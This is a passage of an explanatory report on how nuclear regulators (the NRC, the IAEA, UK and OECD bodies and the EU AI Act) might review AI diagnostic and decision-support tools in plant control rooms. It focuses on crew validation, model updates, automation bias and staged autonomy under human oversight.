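The rules for existing plants may also loosen. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed in September to make licensing of control room staff more flexible at both existing and new plants. A May 2025 executive order gives the agency 18 months to finish its revisions, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, so final rules are due in late November 2026. In a separate proposal for microreactors, Part 57, the NRC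 has asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

### What a NUREG-0711 review would ask

Part 53 requires a design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles", and Part 50 has a similar requirement for some plants. NRC staff use two guidance documents to judge whether an applicant has met the requirement. NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012, covers the design process from the first plan to the finished control room. NUREG-0700, the interface guidelines by O'Hara and Fleger, covers the resulting interface, down to individual displays and alarms.

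Under NUREG-0711, designers first study experience with similar systems and decide which functions to give to people and which to machines. In the task analysis, they break each job into steps and work out what information operators need, how long each step takes and what else they must do at the same time. The analysis guides decisions about staffing, screens, procedures and training. The designers then check that the screens support every task and meet the NUREG-0700 guidelines.

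Integrated system validation comes last. Crews of real operators run scenarios on the complete design in a simulator. The designers must decide in advance what counts as passing. They measure plant performance and the crew's performance, workload and situation awareness. After installation, the plant continues to monitor how well its staff perform.

For the diagnostic program that reports a leak in the letdown line, a reviewer could turn the elements of NUREG-0711 into these questions.

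| Element | Question about the diagnostic program |
|---|---|
| Operating experience | Have similar programs mistaken failed meters for leaks? |
| Function allocation | Who decides on the cause, and who takes over if the program stops? |
| Task analysis | Which readings confirm a leak, and how long does it take to check them? |
| Staffing | Who is free to check while a colleague carries out the procedure? |
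| Important human actions | Could a wrong diagnosis delay an action that the plant's risk assessment relies on? |
| Interface design | Is the holding tank level next to the diagnosis? |
| Procedures | What must the crew do if the tank level contradicts the program? |
| Training | Have crews practised with wrong and missing advice? |
| Validation | Does the crew keep the plant safe when the program is wrong? |
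| Performance monitoring | Do crews still check the tank level two years later? |

NUREG-0700 adds detailed criteria for screen design, including guidelines for automation and computerised operator support. A reviewer can use it to check whether a support system explains its advice and shows how certain that advice is. But a display could meet every guideline and still mislead a busy crew, so validation with crews matters more.

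The scenarios largely determine what a validation can reveal. If the program is right in every scenario, a crew that follows it without checking will do very well. NUREG-0711 calls for scenarios with failed instruments and displays, but designers could meet that expectation by blanking the program's screen, a failure the crew would notice at once. A wrong diagnosis presented confidently on a working screen is a much harder test, and a reviewer should insist on it.

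### When the model changes after the review

A validation applies to the design the crews used in the test. When a plant moves an alarm or rearranges a screen, an engineer can see what has changed and judge whether to repeat part of the test. An updated AI model may look the same on the screen but give different diagnoses.

Even repeating the whole validation might not reveal the effect of an update. If the update changes the program's answer for 5 per cent of fault types, and the validation has 12 scenarios with faults chosen at random, the chance that crews see the same advice as before in all 12 is 0.95^12, or about 54 per cent.

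The update can also make the crew's experience out of date. Operators who know that the old version often confuses broken and blocked lines will check for that mistake. If the new version gets those right but confuses leaks with failed meters, they will check for the wrong mistake. In experiments published in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made an AI system more accurate could still reduce how well the person and the AI performed together, because the new errors were unfamiliar. Their participants were not nuclear operators, but licensed crews also learn where a tool tends to fail.

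A more practical approach would be to run both versions on every fault in the test set and repeat the crew tests only where the answers differ. If the answers differed for 5 per cent of 200 faults, crews would repeat the tests for ten. The plant would also need to tell all its operators which faults had different answers. The performance monitoring in NUREG-0711 could then show whether the operators had adjusted.

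10 CFR 50.59 mainly determines whether the plant needs NRC approval before an update. The rule lets plants make many changes without approval, but not those that would, for example, increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports a July 2026 proposal to let plants use risk assessment results, such as the estimated frequency of core damage, in this decision.

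That would be difficult for a diagnostic program, because the plant would have no measurements of how often crews respond wrongly with the old or the new model. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 years, and a wrong response leads to core damage in one case in 1,000. If crews respond wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the fault adds one in ten million to the yearly probability of core damage. If the new model doubles that error rate, the fault adds two in ten million.

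Another idea in the same proposal might suit AI better. For some methods of safety analysis, the NRC would approve the process a plant uses to show that its models are credible, instead of reviewing each new model. This applies to calculations in the plant's safety report, not advice to operators, but a similar arrangement for decision support could specify in advance which tests every update must pass and which results would require new trials with crews.

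### The NRC's unfinished AI strategy

The NRC's strategic plan for AI covers 2023 to 2027. The IAEA lists the plan's five goals as preparing for decisions on AI applications, organising the NRC's AI work, expanding partnerships, training staff and building knowledge through use cases. As part of this work, the NRC planned to assess how well its existing rules fit AI.

In September 2026 the NRC was rewriting its AI strategy and expected to publish the new version within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Caroline Carusone, who became the agency's chief AI officer in June, said the NRC needs to understand what a plant's AI does, what evidence supports it "and how it could fail". She said the agency does not have to decide whether AI is good or bad.

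Carusone was more specific about the NRC's own employees. She wants them to know when AI is appropriate, how to validate and challenge its output, and when human judgement must prevail. Plants are not obliged to expect the same of their operators, but the list is a reasonable starting point for a training department. The harder task would be teaching operators how to decide that their own judgement should prevail when they have ten minutes to act and the AI's diagnosis is plausible.

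### Three regulators and two trial runs

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on principles for AI. The IAEA reports that it covers human and organisational factors alongside engineering principles, the design of AI systems, their life cycle and the documentation of their safety and security. As part of the safety argument, a developer has to consider how people and the AI will work together and how the organisation will manage the system, and cannot rely only on the model's accuracy. The paper sets no minimum standard for human checks, and each country's regulator would still apply its own rules to an application.

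Two British regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency, have also rehearsed such an application in a regulatory sandbox, using mock safety, security and environmental cases for two uses of AI. In a sandbox, regulators and developers work through how they would assess a new technology before anyone asks to use it. According to the IAEA, the regulators' report recommends introducing AI gradually, understanding the limits of training data, and considering human factors throughout the system's life. It also recommends an AI safety culture to complement the existing one. Developers should state the benefit of the AI compared with existing technology. If a simple alarm would detect the same leak as an AI model, for example, the plant has little reason to use the model and risk operators relying on it too much.

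The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, a group of mostly industrialised countries with nuclear programmes, ran a similar international exercise. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the report on the exercise's first cycle. Regulators, plant licensees and technologists examined an AI application that detects anomalies in live plant data. Over two workshops, they worked through a mock case for its safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection.

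The participants thought such a tool could detect deviations early, improve safety margins and cut costs. They also expected it to raise fears about job losses, the opacity of the model and declining human skill. They suggested independent checks of the data and tight limits to stop the tool from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with more serious safety consequences.

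Their hardest case was a plant that uses AI to justify running closer to its operating limits. Suppose a temperature is normally 20 degrees below its limit and rises by one degree a minute after a certain fault, so the crew has 20 minutes to act. If the plant relies on the AI's monitoring to run 12 degrees closer to the limit, the crew has only eight minutes. The model may be just as accurate as before, but the operators have less than half the time to notice an error.

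For high-stakes decisions, the participants wanted several different barriers so that no single failure would matter too much. Fixed rules or a physics model could confirm the AI's output, or operators could use the AI only as a second opinion on conventional analysis. Either approach would help operators more than a better explanation from the same model, provided that the AI and the other method do not depend on the same faulty sensor.

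The participants also said that live plant data could benefit regulators as well as operators, but that a regulator who can see an anomaly may come under pressure to act on it. An operator might also assume that silence from the regulator means approval. The participants saw a possible shift in legal responsibility as a challenge and recommended a group to write technical guidance on AI, including validation and how to express uncertainty. The exercise tested only arguments, so it gives no evidence on whether operators would notice a wrong anomaly report.

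### Is the human a backstop?

The IAEA warns about complacency, noting that a person who is in the loop as a backstop for the AI but accepts all its recommendations is not serving as a backstop. It therefore advises anyone evaluating an AI system to also consider how its users perform.

If an AI is right in 95 per cent of cases, an operator who accepts every recommendation will be too. An operator who catches four in five of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 2 per cent of the right ones will be right in about 97 per cent (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.971). An evaluation of the model alone would give the same result for both operators.

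The IAEA also expects operators to know when to intervene, what to do when they do, and what to monitor. It does not specify how a plant should show that its operators can do this. Showing it would require tests in which the AI sometimes gives wrong advice.

The IAEA's suggestion about autonomy is more doubtful. An AI system would first make recommendations while people run the plant as usual. As experience grows, the system would get more responsibility under human oversight, and if it performs well, it could become fully autonomous. The plant should document this strategy and specify how it will measure performance at each stage.

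This is sensible for routine work. A system that adjusts reactor power 20 times a day for two years without an error has made 14,600 adjustments, so its true error rate in similar conditions is probably below about 1 in 4,900 (at 95 per cent confidence). But an operator is there largely for unusual conditions. A fault that occurs on average once in ten years has an 82 per cent chance of not occurring in those two years, in which case the system's record contains no information about how it handles that fault.

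Waiting longer would hardly help. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system mishandles fewer than one in 100 such faults, it would have to handle about 300 of them without error. That would take 3,000 years of operation at one reactor, or about 32 years if all 94 US reactors used the same system and their experience were comparable. Simulators can supply 300 faults in weeks, but these would include only faults that somebody thought to simulate.

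Supervision can also make the system look more reliable than it is. For example, a system might make 20 wrong proposals in two years. Operators stop 18 of them, and the other two happen to do no harm. The plant has had no incidents and might conclude that the system is ready to work alone, but without supervision, all 20 would have gone ahead. The measure of success must therefore include every correction the operators made. Even that count becomes less reliable as operators grow used to the system.

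The IAEA says a plant should reduce an AI system's autonomy if the system's performance declines. This works only if the plant still has people who can take over the task. By then, the plant may have fewer staff and its operators may have had little practice, so it should have to prove that it can reverse each increase in autonomy before making it. The IAEA also recommends strictly limiting what an AI system can do, letting humans override it and separating it from safety-critical systems. These protections are a better basis for autonomy than a record without failures, because they don't depend on anyone having seen a rare fault before.

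### The European Union's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, detect malfunctions, ignore or reverse its recommendations, and stop it safely.

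Article 14 also requires the system's design and documentation to enable the people overseeing it to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, particularly when it gives recommendations for people to act on. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, warning people that the aid could fail worked less well than letting them experience its failures. Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers must catch. A provider could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and argue that it had met this part of the law, although a regulator might reasonably ask for more.

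The EU AI Act has no general exemption for nuclear plants, but it does not list them as a high-risk category either, so a plant's AI is not automatically high-risk. The most relevant high-risk entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property.

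The letdown diagnostic program could fit this definition if a wrong diagnosis might lead operators to disable equipment they need. The plant could argue that a failure of the program would not endanger anyone, because its protection systems would shut the reactor down safely whatever the program displayed. A tool that sorts condition reports poses a less direct danger, though it might bury a report of a serious defect. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and this exemption might cover sorting. A document search assistant would probably fall outside the category unless the plant used its answers directly to operate safety equipment.

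European plants have time to settle these questions. The high-risk duties for this category were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The 2024 text also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A plant that installs a diagnostic program before the deadline and replaces its model in 2028 would have to decide whether the new model counts as a significant change.
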